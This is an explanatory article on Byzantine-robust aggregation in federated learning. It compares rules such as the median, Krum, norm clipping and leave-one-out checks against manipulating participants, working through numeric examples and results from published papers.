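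Both rules work with three or more participants when one is manipulating, and in general when fewer than half are (n > 2f). For each parameter, the output then always lies between the smallest and largest honest values. But an output within that range can still leave out every honest update. If three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change, because only one participant sends a nonzero value for each parameter and the median discards it as an outlier.

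*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) studies all rules whose output stays inside this box of honest values. The accuracy this guarantees gets worse with the square root of the number of parameters. A server could instead require the output to be a weighted average of honest updates, but with one manipulator this takes at least two more participants than the model has parameters.

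### Comparing whole updates

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Each update, however distant, pulls on that point with the same strength, so E can choose the direction of its pull but can't make it stronger. In the example, the result is (2.02, 2.28). This rule also needs n > 2f.

Krum, the rule from the 2018 experiments, returns the single participant's update that has the lowest score. *LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains that the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of manipulators to guard against. With five participants and one manipulator, that means two neighbours. A and C score 3, B scores 2, D scores 15, and E scores at least 75 in either case, so Krum returns B's update, (2, 2). The rule needs n > 2f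 + 2, or at least five participants for one manipulator.

Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, and practitioners tend to prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues proved resilience only for a version that recomputes the scores after each pick. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved resilience for the simpler version that sorts the scores once. Their scoring counts one more neighbour, so both Krum and Multi-Krum need only n > 2f. In the example, the extra neighbour makes Krum pick C, which happens to equal the honest average.

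*Bulyan* uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then averages the values nearest the group's median for each parameter. It needs more participants, and the version Tijani and colleagues use requires at least eight when there is one manipulator.

A filter by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, looks for the direction in which the updates differ most:

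1. Give every update a weight of 1 and compute the weighted average.
2. Find the direction in which the updates vary most around that average.
3. Lower each update's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the average in that direction, so that the farthest update gets zero.
4. Repeat until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, and return the average from the pass with the least variation.

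On the five updates, E's weight falls to zero in the first pass in both cases.

Rules that compare updates have to see each one separately, so they cannot be used with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum. Tijani and colleagues instead had each participant send a small table of its model's responses to artificial inputs, 100 numbers for a ten-class task, and used Krum to compare the tables. In their tests, the rules modified this way withstood every attack that the original rules withstood. But participants compute their own tables, so a manipulator could send an honest-looking table with a bad update. Tijani and colleagues leave that case to future work.

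### Using only the length of an update

*Comparative gradient elimination*, or norm elimination, sorts the updates by length, drops the f longest and adds up the rest. If E sends (12, −7), the rule drops E's update and recovers the honest average, (2, 3), exactly. If E sends (−2, −3), the longest update is D's, so the rule drops honest D and keeps E. The remaining four updates average (0.75, 1), which is farther from (2, 3) than the plain average of all five.

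*Norm clipping* shortens long updates instead of dropping them. The server multiplies each update g by min{1, C/‖g‖}, so none is longer than the cap C. With a cap of 6, the honest updates stay as they are and E's (12, −7) shrinks to about (5.2, −3.0). Replacing one update with another can then move the average of n updates by at most 2C/n. This limit is 2.4 with five participants but very small with thousands, which helps explain why a simple cap did so well in the large-system tests of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

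| Rule | Fewest participants for one manipulator | Result if E sends (12, −7) | Error | Result if E sends (−2, −3) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | no number is enough | (4, 1) | 2.83 | (1.2, 1.8) | 1.44 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | (2, 2) | 1.00 | (2, 2) | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | (2.33, 2.33) | 0.75 | (1.67, 2.33) | 0.75 |
| Geometric median | 3 | (2.02, 2.28) | 0.72 | (1.72, 2.26) | 0.79 |
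| Krum, two neighbours | 5 | (2, 2) | 1.00 | (2, 2) | 1.00 |
| Variance filter | 3 | (1.99, 2.97) | 0.03 | (1.89, 2.77) | 0.25 |
| Norm elimination | 4 at best | (2, 3) | 0 | (0.75, 1) | 2.36 |
| Norm clipping, cap 6 | no minimum, but no fixed guarantee | (2.64, 1.80) | 1.36 | (1.2, 1.8) | 1.44 |

The rules would rank differently with other updates. Norm elimination ranks best in one column and worst in the other.

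### How good a rule can be in one round

Researchers compare rules by a *robustness coefficient*, κ. A rule has coefficient κ if its squared error is never more than κ times the honest spread, which is the average squared distance between the honest updates and their average. In the example, the honest spread is 2.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for five participants with one of them lying. Suppose four participants send 0 and one sends 1. If the one that sent 1 is lying, the honest participants all agree, so the rule has to return 0. The server receives the same values if one of the participants that sent 0 is lying, so the rule returns 0 then too, ignoring the honest participant that sent 1. In that case the honest average is 0.25 and the honest spread is 3/16, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/16, a third of the spread.

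For ten participants and one manipulator, the lower limit on the coefficient is 0.125. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) collects proven coefficients that work out at 0.84 for the trimmed mean and 5.06 for both medians. The bounds of Bareilles and colleagues give 6.56 for Krum and 2.62 for Multi-Krum when it averages nine updates. These four figures are proven worst-case upper limits, and the true coefficients may be lower.

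Krum's can't be much lower, though. Bareilles and colleagues show that with one manipulator it is at least 0.8 for ten participants. This minimum approaches 1 as the group grows, while the limit for rules in general approaches 0. Krum returns one participant's update, so having more participants doesn't average out the noise in it.

The figure for the filter of Allouah and colleagues is also 0.84, but it is relative to the honest updates' spread in the single direction where they vary most, rather than their total spread across all directions. With d parameters, the total can be up to d times as large, so this guarantee can be much stronger for big models.

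### An experiment with six participants

Liu and colleagues tested norm elimination and the trimmed mean on a regression problem small enough to check by hand. Each of six participants has one data point, consisting of a direction aᵢ and a noisy measurement bᵢ of aᵢ·x, where the true model x is (1, 1). Each participant's loss is (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)². The six directions range from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.5), and no two are parallel, so any four participants determine both parameters. The data would be exactly redundant without noise, but with noise they have (2, ε)-redundancy for ε = 0.0890.

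Participant 1 deviates, and the best model for the other five is (1.0780, 0.9825). In some runs participant 1 sent its true gradient reversed. In others it sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. After 500 rounds, the distances from the honest best model were:

| Rule | Reversed gradient | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Norm elimination | 0.0239 | 0.00005 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.0167 | 0.0015 |

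All four errors are below ε. This doesn't contradict the theorem that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, because that theorem is about the worst case.

The 0.0239 is hard to reconcile with the published data. At the model where that run ended, participant 1's reversed gradient is about 0.29 long, and the longest honest gradient is about 0.08. Norm elimination should therefore drop participant 1 and keep moving towards the honest best model, so the rule may do better here than the table shows.

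The more important problem is that the experiment doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem it accompanies. Liu and colleagues prove that norm elimination is resilient if

f/n < 1/(1 + 2μ/γ)

where μ again limits how quickly honest gradients can change, and γ is the least curvature of the average honest cost. They give μ = 2 and γ = 0.712 for this problem, so f/n has to be below about 0.151. One participant in six is about 0.167. (Their appendix gives 1 and 0.356 instead, but the ratio is the same.)

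With a seventh participant and the same constants, the condition would hold, but the theorem would only guarantee an error below about 18, which is useless for a model near (1, 1). Even with a hundred participants, the guaranteed bound would be about 1.07, which is about 45 times the error in the experiment.

The trimmed mean's guarantee doesn't apply here either. Its theorem requires any two honest gradients to differ by less than γ/(μ√d) (about 0.25 here) times the length of the longer one. But at a model that fits participant 2's data point perfectly, participant 2's gradient is zero, so it differs from participant 3's gradient by the full length of participant 3's. The condition fails in the same way whenever two honest participants have different best models, so the theorem covers little beyond the case where all honest participants share the same best model.

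These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may still work in a system that doesn't meet them. For these six participants, one can show directly that it does. When norm elimination drops an honest gradient, participant 1's gradient can't be longer than the one dropped. Whichever honest gradient is dropped, if the model is more than about 0.25 from the honest best model, the other four pull it closer harder than a gradient of that length can push it away. So the error ends up at about 0.25 or less whatever participant 1 sends.

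A calculation like this covers every possible deviation, whereas the experiment tried two. But it needs the honest participants' data, which a federated server doesn't have. Liu and colleagues also note that ε, μ and γ are hard to compute for neural networks. They trained a neural network with 431,080 parameters and ten participants, three of whom deviated, and found that both rules came close to the results of training without faults. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about the deviations they tried.

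### Small deviations over many rounds

A manipulated update that looks ordinary is harder to defend against than an extreme one. Honest updates differ from each other because participants have different data and compute their gradients on random batches. Any rule that accepts honest updates also has to accept a manipulated one that differs from the rest by a similar amount, so the rule limits the manipulator's effect in each round without removing it.

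A manipulator's small effects can add up over many rounds. Suppose random errors move the model by 0.05 per round, each time in a new direction, and a manipulator moves it by 0.01 per round, always in the same direction. Random errors largely cancel, so after 400 rounds they move the model by about 0.05 × √400 = 1, while the manipulator moves it by 0.01 × 400 = 4.

In practice the shift stops growing at some point. As the model moves away from the one that best fits the honest participants' data, their gradients pull it back more strongly, until they balance the manipulator's push. The drift stays small in directions where the honest participants have plenty of data, because the pull is strong there, but the same small push can move the model a long way in directions where they have little.

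One reply is to make the honest updates more alike, so that there is less room to hide among them. Instead of its latest gradient g, each honest participant sends its *momentum*, a running average of its past gradients:

m_new = β·m_old + (1 − β)·g

With β = 0.9, the random part of the spread among honest participants falls to about (1 − β)/(1 + β), or one nineteenth, of what it was. The manipulator can still send anything, but it must stay within a much narrower range to look normal.

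Averaging gradients over time doesn't reduce the spread caused by lasting differences between participants' data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) gives a two-part bound on the honest spread, and momentum shrinks only the part that comes from random batches. Similarly, in Allouah and colleagues' convergence theorem, where participants send momentum, the error due to noise fades as the number of rounds grows, but an error proportional to κ times the heterogeneity of the honest data remains. Momentum also suits systems where participants take part often. A hospital that joins every round has a long series of recent gradients to average, while a phone that the server picks once a month doesn't.

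### Assuming too few or too many manipulators

Most of these rules need a setting for the number of manipulators to expect, written f̂. The server rarely knows the true number f.

Setting f̂ too low can ruin the result. Suppose five participants use a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, but two of them are manipulators who each send 1,000. The rule drops one of these values and averages the other with two honest ones, so the result is above 300 if the honest values are near 1. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a rule that is robust to f̂ manipulators may offer no protection against f̂ + 1.

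Setting f̂ too high costs accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that the coefficient of any rule robust to f̂ manipulators is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) when f of them are present. For ten participants this gives:

| Assumed number f̂ | Nobody manipulates | One participant manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A server that prepares for four manipulators when there is only one accepts a minimum coefficient about six times as high as necessary, because a rule prepared to ignore four outlying updates will also ignore four honest ones. The coordinate-wise median doesn't require the server to estimate the number of manipulators, but its coefficient for ten participants is 0.67 even when nobody manipulates, the same as the minimum for a rule that assumes four.

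Chen and colleagues also show that one rule comes within a factor of 84 of the minimum. The rule replaces each update with the average of its n − f̂ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies Krum. That factor is too large to predict actual errors, but the result shows that the minimum correctly describes how the error grows with f̂. The averaging step helps mainly in large groups. With one manipulator among a hundred participants, it lowers Krum's proven coefficient from about 6.1 to 0.57, but with one among ten it doesn't lower it at all.

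If the server is unsure, it should estimate high, because an overestimate makes the model somewhat worse, while an underestimate can leave the model unprotected.

### Learning the weights during training

All the rules so far use only the current round's updates or their running averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedLAW, which instead learns the participants' weights together with the model. It chooses the model θ and the weights wᵢ to minimize the weighted loss Σ wᵢfᵢ(θ). The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero. With ten participants, s = 9 and t = 1/9, the server has to exclude one participant and weight the others equally. A higher cap allows unequal weights.

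Each round takes two exchanges. Participants send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model. It sends this model to the participants, who return their loss and gradient on it. The server then raises the weight of participants whose original gradients point the same way as the group's gradient at the trial model, and lowers the weight of those with a high loss there. It keeps the s largest weights, sets the rest to zero and adjusts the weights to sum to 1. It then takes the real training step with the new weights.

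Parsa and colleagues prove a bound on the error in each round when n ≥ 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of manipulators. With one manipulator, this requires at least four participants. The proof also requires that no manipulated gradient be longer than the longest honest one, which they say a server can enforce by clipping. Larger batches shrink the part of the bound that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from differences between participants.

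The tests used 200 participants, of whom 10 to 40 percent were malicious. With moderately mixed data and 40 percent of participants training on false labels, the method reached 70.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2 percent for Bulyan, the next best. With more uneven data and 40 percent sending reversed gradients, the lead was smaller, at 59.4 percent against 56.2 percent. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. These results suggest that learned weights help most when there are many manipulators, but they don't show how much a group with only one would gain.

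The objective can also disadvantage honest participants with unusual data. For any given model, the server minimizes the weighted loss by giving as much weight as the cap allows to the participants with the lowest losses. Parsa and colleagues intend the weights to correct imbalances between labels, and in their tests honest participants kept substantial weights. But a hospital whose patients are hard to diagnose will report a high loss even if its data are accurate, and with s = 9 the server has to set one of the ten weights to zero in every round, even if nobody is manipulating.

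## Leave-one-out checks

A robust aggregation rule limits what a manipulator can do in each round, but it doesn't identify the manipulator. In a leave-one-out check, the server takes one participant at a time and compares the result with and without that participant, or compares the participant's report with a prediction based on everyone else's data. The idea comes from statistics. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1977 paper by Cook for the original test, which refits a model without one data point to see how much the model changes.

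### Leaving out one participant, then a second

The slow algorithm that Liu and colleagues use to prove resilience within 2ε is a leave-one-out check that the server applies twice. For one possible manipulator, it works like this:

1. Every participant sends the server its cost function.
2. The server leaves out one participant and finds the best model for the remaining group of n − 1. It then leaves out each member of that group in turn, finds the best model for the n − 2 who remain, and measures how far it is from the group's best model. The largest of these distances is the group's instability.
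3. The server does this for every participant it could leave out first, and outputs the best model of the most stable group.

Suppose five participants report the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and each one's loss is the squared distance between its report and the chosen value. The value that minimizes a group's total loss is then the average of the group's reports.

| Left out first | Average of the other four | Average after leaving out a second | Instability |
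|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the 1s | 2.25 | 1 without the 6, 2.67 without another 1 | 1.25 |

The server picks the group without the 6 and outputs 1. The second removal tests whether the reports within a group are close to each other. The server can detect a group that still contains the outlying report, because removing that report changes the group's average sharply.

There are five groups of four and ten groups of three, so the server solves 15 minimisation problems. With n participants it solves n(n + 1)/2, which is 55 for ten participants and 5,050 for a hundred. That could be manageable for small models. But if ten of the hundred might be manipulating, the server has to compare groups of 90 with groups of 80, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 80.

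To prove the 2ε bound, suppose the costs have (2, ε)-redundancy, and let G be a group of n − 1 honest participants. Leaving out any member of G moves its best model by at most ε, so G's instability is at most ε. The server picks the group S with the lowest instability, so S's instability is also at most ε, even if S includes the manipulator. S and G each lack only one participant, so they share at least n − 2 members, all honest because they belong to G. Let K be a group of n − 2 of them. The server tried K when it measured S's instability, so the server's output is within ε of a best model for K. By redundancy, that model is within ε of a best model for G. The output is therefore at most 2ε from the honest best model.

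A manipulator can get very close to this limit. Suppose the honest reports are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 1.5, and leaving out one report moves it by at most 0.5, so the limit for this group is 1. If the manipulator sends 3.9, the most stable group is 1, 2, 3 and 3.9, with an instability of 0.49. The server then discards the honest report of 0 and outputs 2.475, which is 0.975 from the honest average.

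The algorithm guarantees a good model, but it doesn't reliably identify the manipulator. Even in the first example, the participant that sent 6 may be honest and one of the others may be lying. In that case, the honest average is 2.25, and the server's answer of 1 is off by 1.25. The bound still holds, because the honest reports are so far apart that ε is at least 1.25.

### Comparing a report with the others' prediction

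For least-squares regression, the server can get the leave-one-out check for every participant from one fit. Suppose each participant i has one data point, a direction aᵢ and a report zᵢ of aᵢ·x. The server estimates x from all the reports, and participant i's residual e is the difference between its report and the fitted value. This residual understates how far the report is from the value predicted by the other reports, because including the report pulls the fit towards it.

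Let p be the value that the others' data predict for participant i. If participant i had reported exactly p, its report wouldn't have changed the fit, because the others' best model already matches it. Now raise the report from p to its actual value z. Fitted values in least squares are linear in the reports, so the fitted value rises by a fixed share h of the increase and ends up at p + h(z − p). The residual is what is left over, e = (1 − h)(z − p), and therefore

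z − p = e/(1 − h)

The share h is the participant's *leverage*. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals aᵢᵀ(Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ when the data determine the model. When the model is an average of five reports, each report has leverage 1/5. In the example, the average of all five is 2, so the report of 6 has a residual of 4. Dividing by 1 − h = 0.8 gives 5, which is the difference between 6 and the other participants' average of 1.

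This correction can reveal a liar that ordinary residuals don't. In the earlier example, participants A, B, C and D reported x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and C sent 7 instead of 5. The ordinary residuals of A, B and C are all 0.67 in size, and D's is 0. But A and B have leverage 1/3, while C and D have leverage 2/3, so the leave-one-out residuals are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. C's residual equals the size of its lie because the others' prediction doesn't depend on what C reports.

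Leverages always add up to the number of parameters. With two parameters, they average a half across four participants and are both 1 if there are only two participants. Adding parameters therefore raises the average leverage unless more data are added too.

High leverage makes a check less sensitive. If honest reports have random errors with standard deviation σ, an honest leave-one-out residual has standard deviation σ/√(1 − h), because the prediction becomes less certain as the others' data become scarcer. Suppose the server raises an alarm at three standard deviations. The table shows how large a lie has to be to reach that threshold, ignoring the noise in that particular report, and how far a lie of that size moves the fitted value:

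| Leverage | Lie that reaches the threshold | Resulting shift in the fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4σ | 0.7σ |
| 0.5 | 4.2σ | 2.1σ |
| 0.9 | 9.5σ | 8.5σ |
| 0.99 | 30σ | 29.7σ |

A participant with high leverage can tell bigger lies without triggering the alarm, and more of each lie ends up in the model.

High leverage can also get an honest participant accused. Suppose four participants report the height of a straight line at the points 0, 1, 2 and 10. The true height is 0 everywhere, but the participant at 2 reports 1. Its leave-one-out residual is 1. When the server leaves out the honest participant at 10, the other three reports fit a rising line that predicts a height of 4.83 there, so the honest participant's residual is almost five times the manipulator's in absolute value.

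The remedy is to divide each leave-one-out residual by its standard deviation. With σ = 1, this gives 0.85 for the liar and 0.75 for the honest participant. Without noise, a lone liar's scaled residual is always the largest or tied for largest. But a little noise could easily reverse the order of these two values, so a server that excludes whoever has the largest scaled residual will sometimes exclude the participant with the most unusual data.

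### Participants with several data points

A participant in federated learning usually has many examples, and the server has to leave them all out together. Suppose a participant holds 60 of 100 examples and falsely reports 6 for each of them, while the other 40 examples are honest and equal 1. The overall average is 4. If the server leaves out only one false example, the other 59 keep the average close to 4, and the residual of the omitted example only rises from 2 to 2.02. The honest examples look worse, with residuals of about −3. If the server leaves out the whole participant, it compares the false examples with only the honest ones. The participant's leverage is 0.6, so its residual rises from 2 to 2/0.4 = 5.

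In general, participant i's residuals form a vector eᵢ, and a matrix Hᵢ = Aᵢ(Σⱼ AⱼᵀAⱼ)⁻¹Aᵢᵀ takes the place of h, where the rows of Aᵢ are the directions of its data points. The same argument as before gives the leave-one-out residuals as

(I − Hᵢ)⁻¹eᵢ

The eigenvalues of Hᵢ are the participant's leverages for different combinations of its reports, and they can be low for one combination and high for another. For example, suppose five hospitals each have a data point on a common disease, and only the first also has one on a rare disease. If the model has one parameter for each disease, the first hospital's leverage is 0.2 for the common disease and 1 for the rare one. Nobody can check what it reports about the rare disease, but its average leverage of 0.6 doesn't show this.

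The formula is undefined when a participant's leverage h is 1. In that case, the others' data leave some direction d undetermined, so the model can move along d without affecting how well it fits anyone else. Least squares therefore matches the participant's report exactly, whatever the report is. The residual is always 0, and dividing it by 1 − h gives 0/0. No other statistic would help, because nobody else's data cover d.

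### Testing updates on held-out examples

The regression formula doesn't apply exactly to neural networks, so researchers have mostly used a simpler check. The server combines a round's updates twice, once with one participant's update and once without it, and tests both models on its own examples. This check is a version of *reject on negative impact*, which *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), by Fang and colleagues, credits to Barreno and colleagues. The original method removes training examples that make a model perform noticeably worse, such as malicious emails in a spam filter's training data.

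Fang and colleagues designed two such tests for federated learning. For each update, the server computes one model with the update and one without it. *Error-rate-based rejection*, which adapts reject on negative impact, compares how many validation examples each model gets wrong. *Loss-based rejection* compares the models' losses, which also reflect how confident the models are. It adapts TRIM, an earlier method that removes training examples with a large negative impact on the loss. In both tests, the server removes the c most harmful updates, where c is the largest number of manipulators it expects, and combines the rest. A third version removes every update that either test would reject.

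They tested this on handwritten digits with 100 participants, 20 of them compromised, and a validation set of only 100 images. The figures below are error rates on test images:

| Aggregation rule | Attack designed against | No attack or rejection | Attack, no rejection | Error-rate test | Loss test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
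| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The loss test removed all the damage in two cases, but in the last two rows every test made things worse. Fang and colleagues explain that the defences can remove honest updates. The error-rate test probably did badly because leaving out one of 100 updates rarely changes the answer on even one of 100 images, whereas the loss changes a little every time.

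Krum is poorly suited to this kind of test. It outputs a single update, so leaving out one of the other 99 usually changes nothing. If the chosen update is malicious and the sender's accomplices have sent similar ones, Krum will probably choose one of those when the server leaves out the original. Models A and B are then about equally bad, so the malicious update appears harmless. A lone manipulator has no accomplices, so these results may be too pessimistic for that case.

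Newer tests often skip comparing results with and without each participant. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), a trusted server scores each update with its own loss function and keeps only the best. This requires just one honest participant per round, but depends heavily on how well the server's loss represents the real task.

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for backdoors, a form of targeted sabotage in which the model gives wrong answers only when the input contains a trigger. The server takes a copy of each participant's model, mixes in a little of the round's average update, and trains it for 12 steps to do worse on ten clean images. It then rejects participants whose loss rises unusually far compared with the median participant's.

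With 20 participants, four of them malicious, the test rejected 95.2 percent of the malicious participants and 1.65 percent of the honest ones. Backdoors worked 0.53 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent under plain averaging and 81.6 percent under Multi-Krum. On a different dataset and network, without recalibration, backdoors worked 26.1 percent of the time, versus 48.7 percent under the strongest comparable method, which had 500 images. The approach is promising, but its threshold needs to be set for each system.

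### Useful updates and consistent updates

Many systems use leave-one-out comparisons to score how much each participant contributes, sometimes in order to pay them. If v measures a model's performance on the server's test data, participant i's score is

v(model with everyone) − v(model without i)

The leave-one-out score can miss a manipulator, even though a harmful participant should score badly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested the score with eight participants whose data came from the same distribution. One participant multiplied the parameters of its local model by a factor such as ten. Neither the leave-one-out score nor the *Shapley value*, which averages a participant's added performance over all the groups it could join, detected the manipulation. With two attackers, both scores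 ranked the attackers above the honest participants on one of the three datasets.

In the main experiment, the server gave updates less weight the farther they were from an estimated true update. The attacker's weight was close to zero, so leaving the attacker out made little difference and its score looked normal, although its weight clearly identified it.

That doesn't explain why the leave-one-out score also failed when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with plain averaging. One likely reason is that a model can be far from the honest average and still have nearly the same accuracy. If seven honest models are all close to w and the eighth is 10w, their average is about 2.1w. A classifier chooses the class with the highest output, and roughly doubling every parameter can make all the outputs larger without changing which one is highest. Comparing the lengths of the parameter vectors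 would have exposed the attacker.

A usefulness score measures whether the model does better on the server's test data when the participant is included, while a consistency check tests whether the participant's report fits what the others' data imply. Suppose the reports are again 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, but the server's test examples average 2. Adding the 6 moves the average of the reports from 1 to 2, so the least consistent report is also the most useful.

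A participant can exploit this deliberately. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, considered a selfish participant that knows the server's validation data and fits its update to them. This raises the participant's score and also lowers the shared model's loss. Pejo and colleagues see this as an attack on the fairness of the rewards rather than on the model, but the participant still breaks the protocol and gets a higher score for it.

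Honest participants can also get low scores. If the data are exactly redundant, leaving out any one participant doesn't change the best model, so everyone's score is zero. The only hospital with data on a rare disease will get a high score if the test set includes that disease, but nobody can check what it reports. When the other participants know little about something, one participant's data on it tend to be more useful, but the consistency check also tends to be weaker.

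### The cost of leaving someone out

An exact leave-one-out test of a finished model requires retraining it from scratch without the participant. Xue and colleagues point out that testing everyone takes one extra training run per participant. Leaving out a participant in only one round takes much less computation, because the server only has to recombine that round's other updates. For eight participants, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 18 seconds per round for leave-one-out scores and 292 seconds for Shapley values.

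Leaving a participant out of a single round misses the effect of what it did in earlier rounds. Xue and colleagues separate the effect of a participant's current update from the effect it has already had on the model from which everyone else starts the round. If the server picks 5 of 100 participants, the single-round check gives the other 95 a score of exactly zero, even if one of them corrupted the model the round before. Estimates from gradients and curvature can recover some of this earlier influence without retraining. Such shortcuts can be very fast, and Tang, Zhou and Mamun (2025), in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, report up to 450 times less aggregation overhead than with Shapley-based methods.

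Retraining also needs the participants' cooperation, since the server doesn't have their data. A manipulator takes part in every run except the one that leaves it out, and it can behave differently each time. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that participants can distort scores by misreporting the subsets of data they use for retraining. A manipulator could, for example, make a rival appear harmful by doing good work in the run without the rival and bad work in the runs that include it. Liu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this because participants send a complete cost function once and can't change it afterwards.

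Excluding a participant, even correctly, deprives the model of the honest data that participant could have contributed. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured this loss on medical datasets with four to six hospitals or regions. For each hospital, it compared three training runs: one in which the hospital was honest, one without it, and one in which it attacked. The difference between the first two is the loss from missing data, and the difference between the second and third is the damage from the attack. The run without the hospital still drew that hospital's random numbers, without using them, so that the others would train on the same batches in the same order in almost all runs.

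The table shows the changes in percentage points when the largest hospital attacked. Cleveland has 41 percent of the training data on heart disease, and the largest skin-image centre has 53 percent of the images. The attack figures are averages over several attacks.

| Aggregation rule | Cleveland: missing data | Cleveland: attack | Skin centre: missing data | Skin centre: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
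| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median weighted by data | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |

The ordinary median lost almost 19 points when Cleveland attacked, and it would have lost just as much if Cleveland had not taken part. The median therefore blocked the attack, and the loss came from not having Cleveland's data. The weighted median did fail on the skin images. One centre had more than half the weight, so the median was always that centre's update, whether honest or not.

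A server can't make this comparison during real training, because a lying hospital never sends it the honest version of its contribution. The server has to decide whether to exclude a participant without knowing how much good data it would lose. Wrongly excluding a participant can also harm that participant. Malkani found that staying out of the group could lower a hospital's accuracy by up to 34.4 points on its own heart patients and by up to 42 points on the skin images.

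### When the server sees only the sum

All these checks need to separate one participant's update from the others. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent that, because a single update can reveal a lot about a participant's private data. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random to the server, but the masks cancel when the server adds all the updates together, leaving the true sum.

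A server-side leave-one-out check would undo the protection of secure aggregation, which is supposed to hide each participant's update from the server. The check requires the sum of the updates with and without participant i, and subtracting one from the other gives participant i's update. Any method that gives the server both sums therefore reveals that update, however well it protects each sum separately.

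Participant i can still do the calculation, since it knows its own update and receives the new model. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that the check then becomes self-evaluation, in which each participant computes its own score and reports it to the server. A selfish participant can report a better score than the one it computed.

The proposed Everybody-Else score uses only what the other participants report. To score participant i, every other participant j compares the full model with one that contains only j's update, and compares the model without j's update with the old model. Participant i's update is in the larger group in all of these comparisons, while each other participant's update is missing from that group in some of them. Adding up the comparisons therefore gives an indirect estimate of i's contribution, which i can't change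 by lying about its own performance.

A participant can still cheat indirectly because the scores are rescaled to a fixed total. If a participant understates the gains in its own comparisons, everyone else's scores fall and its share rises. With three equal participants, one that reports zero gains raises its share from a third to a half. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also assume that participants train honestly and can manipulate only the scores, so the method is better suited to dividing rewards than to catching a saboteur.

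Some robust rules can work without individual updates. Tijani and colleagues note that the geometric median is compatible with secure aggregation, because participants can compute it through a series of secure averages. But it doesn't identify the manipulator. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) gives up some privacy to do so. It puts participants into overlapping groups, and the server sees only the sum for each group. The server tests each sum for signs of manipulation and uses the pattern of failed tests to work out who is responsible, much as laboratories pool blood samples to find one infected person.

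For one manipulator among seven participants, three groups are enough if the tests never make mistakes:

- Group 1 contains participants 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains participants 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 3 contains participants 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Every participant belongs to a different combination of groups. For example, if groups 1 and 3 fail and group 2 passes, the manipulator is participant 5. However the server adds or subtracts the three sums, the result still mixes the updates of at least four participants. By the measure of Xhemrishi and colleagues, this gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among four participants instead of seven.

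In their experiments with 15 participants, some of whom trained on false labels, the method found most of the malicious ones with few false alarms and clearly outperformed the securely computed geometric median. But real tests make mistakes, and a manipulated update is harder to notice once it is mixed with several honest ones. Smaller groups make manipulation easier to notice but reveal more about each participant's data to the server.

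## Estimating a participant's influence without retraining

An influence estimate predicts how the model would change if a participant were left out, using only gradients and curvature from the original training run. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Hampel on robust statistics and credits Koh and Liang with adapting it to deep learning in 2017.

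### Turning down one participant's weight

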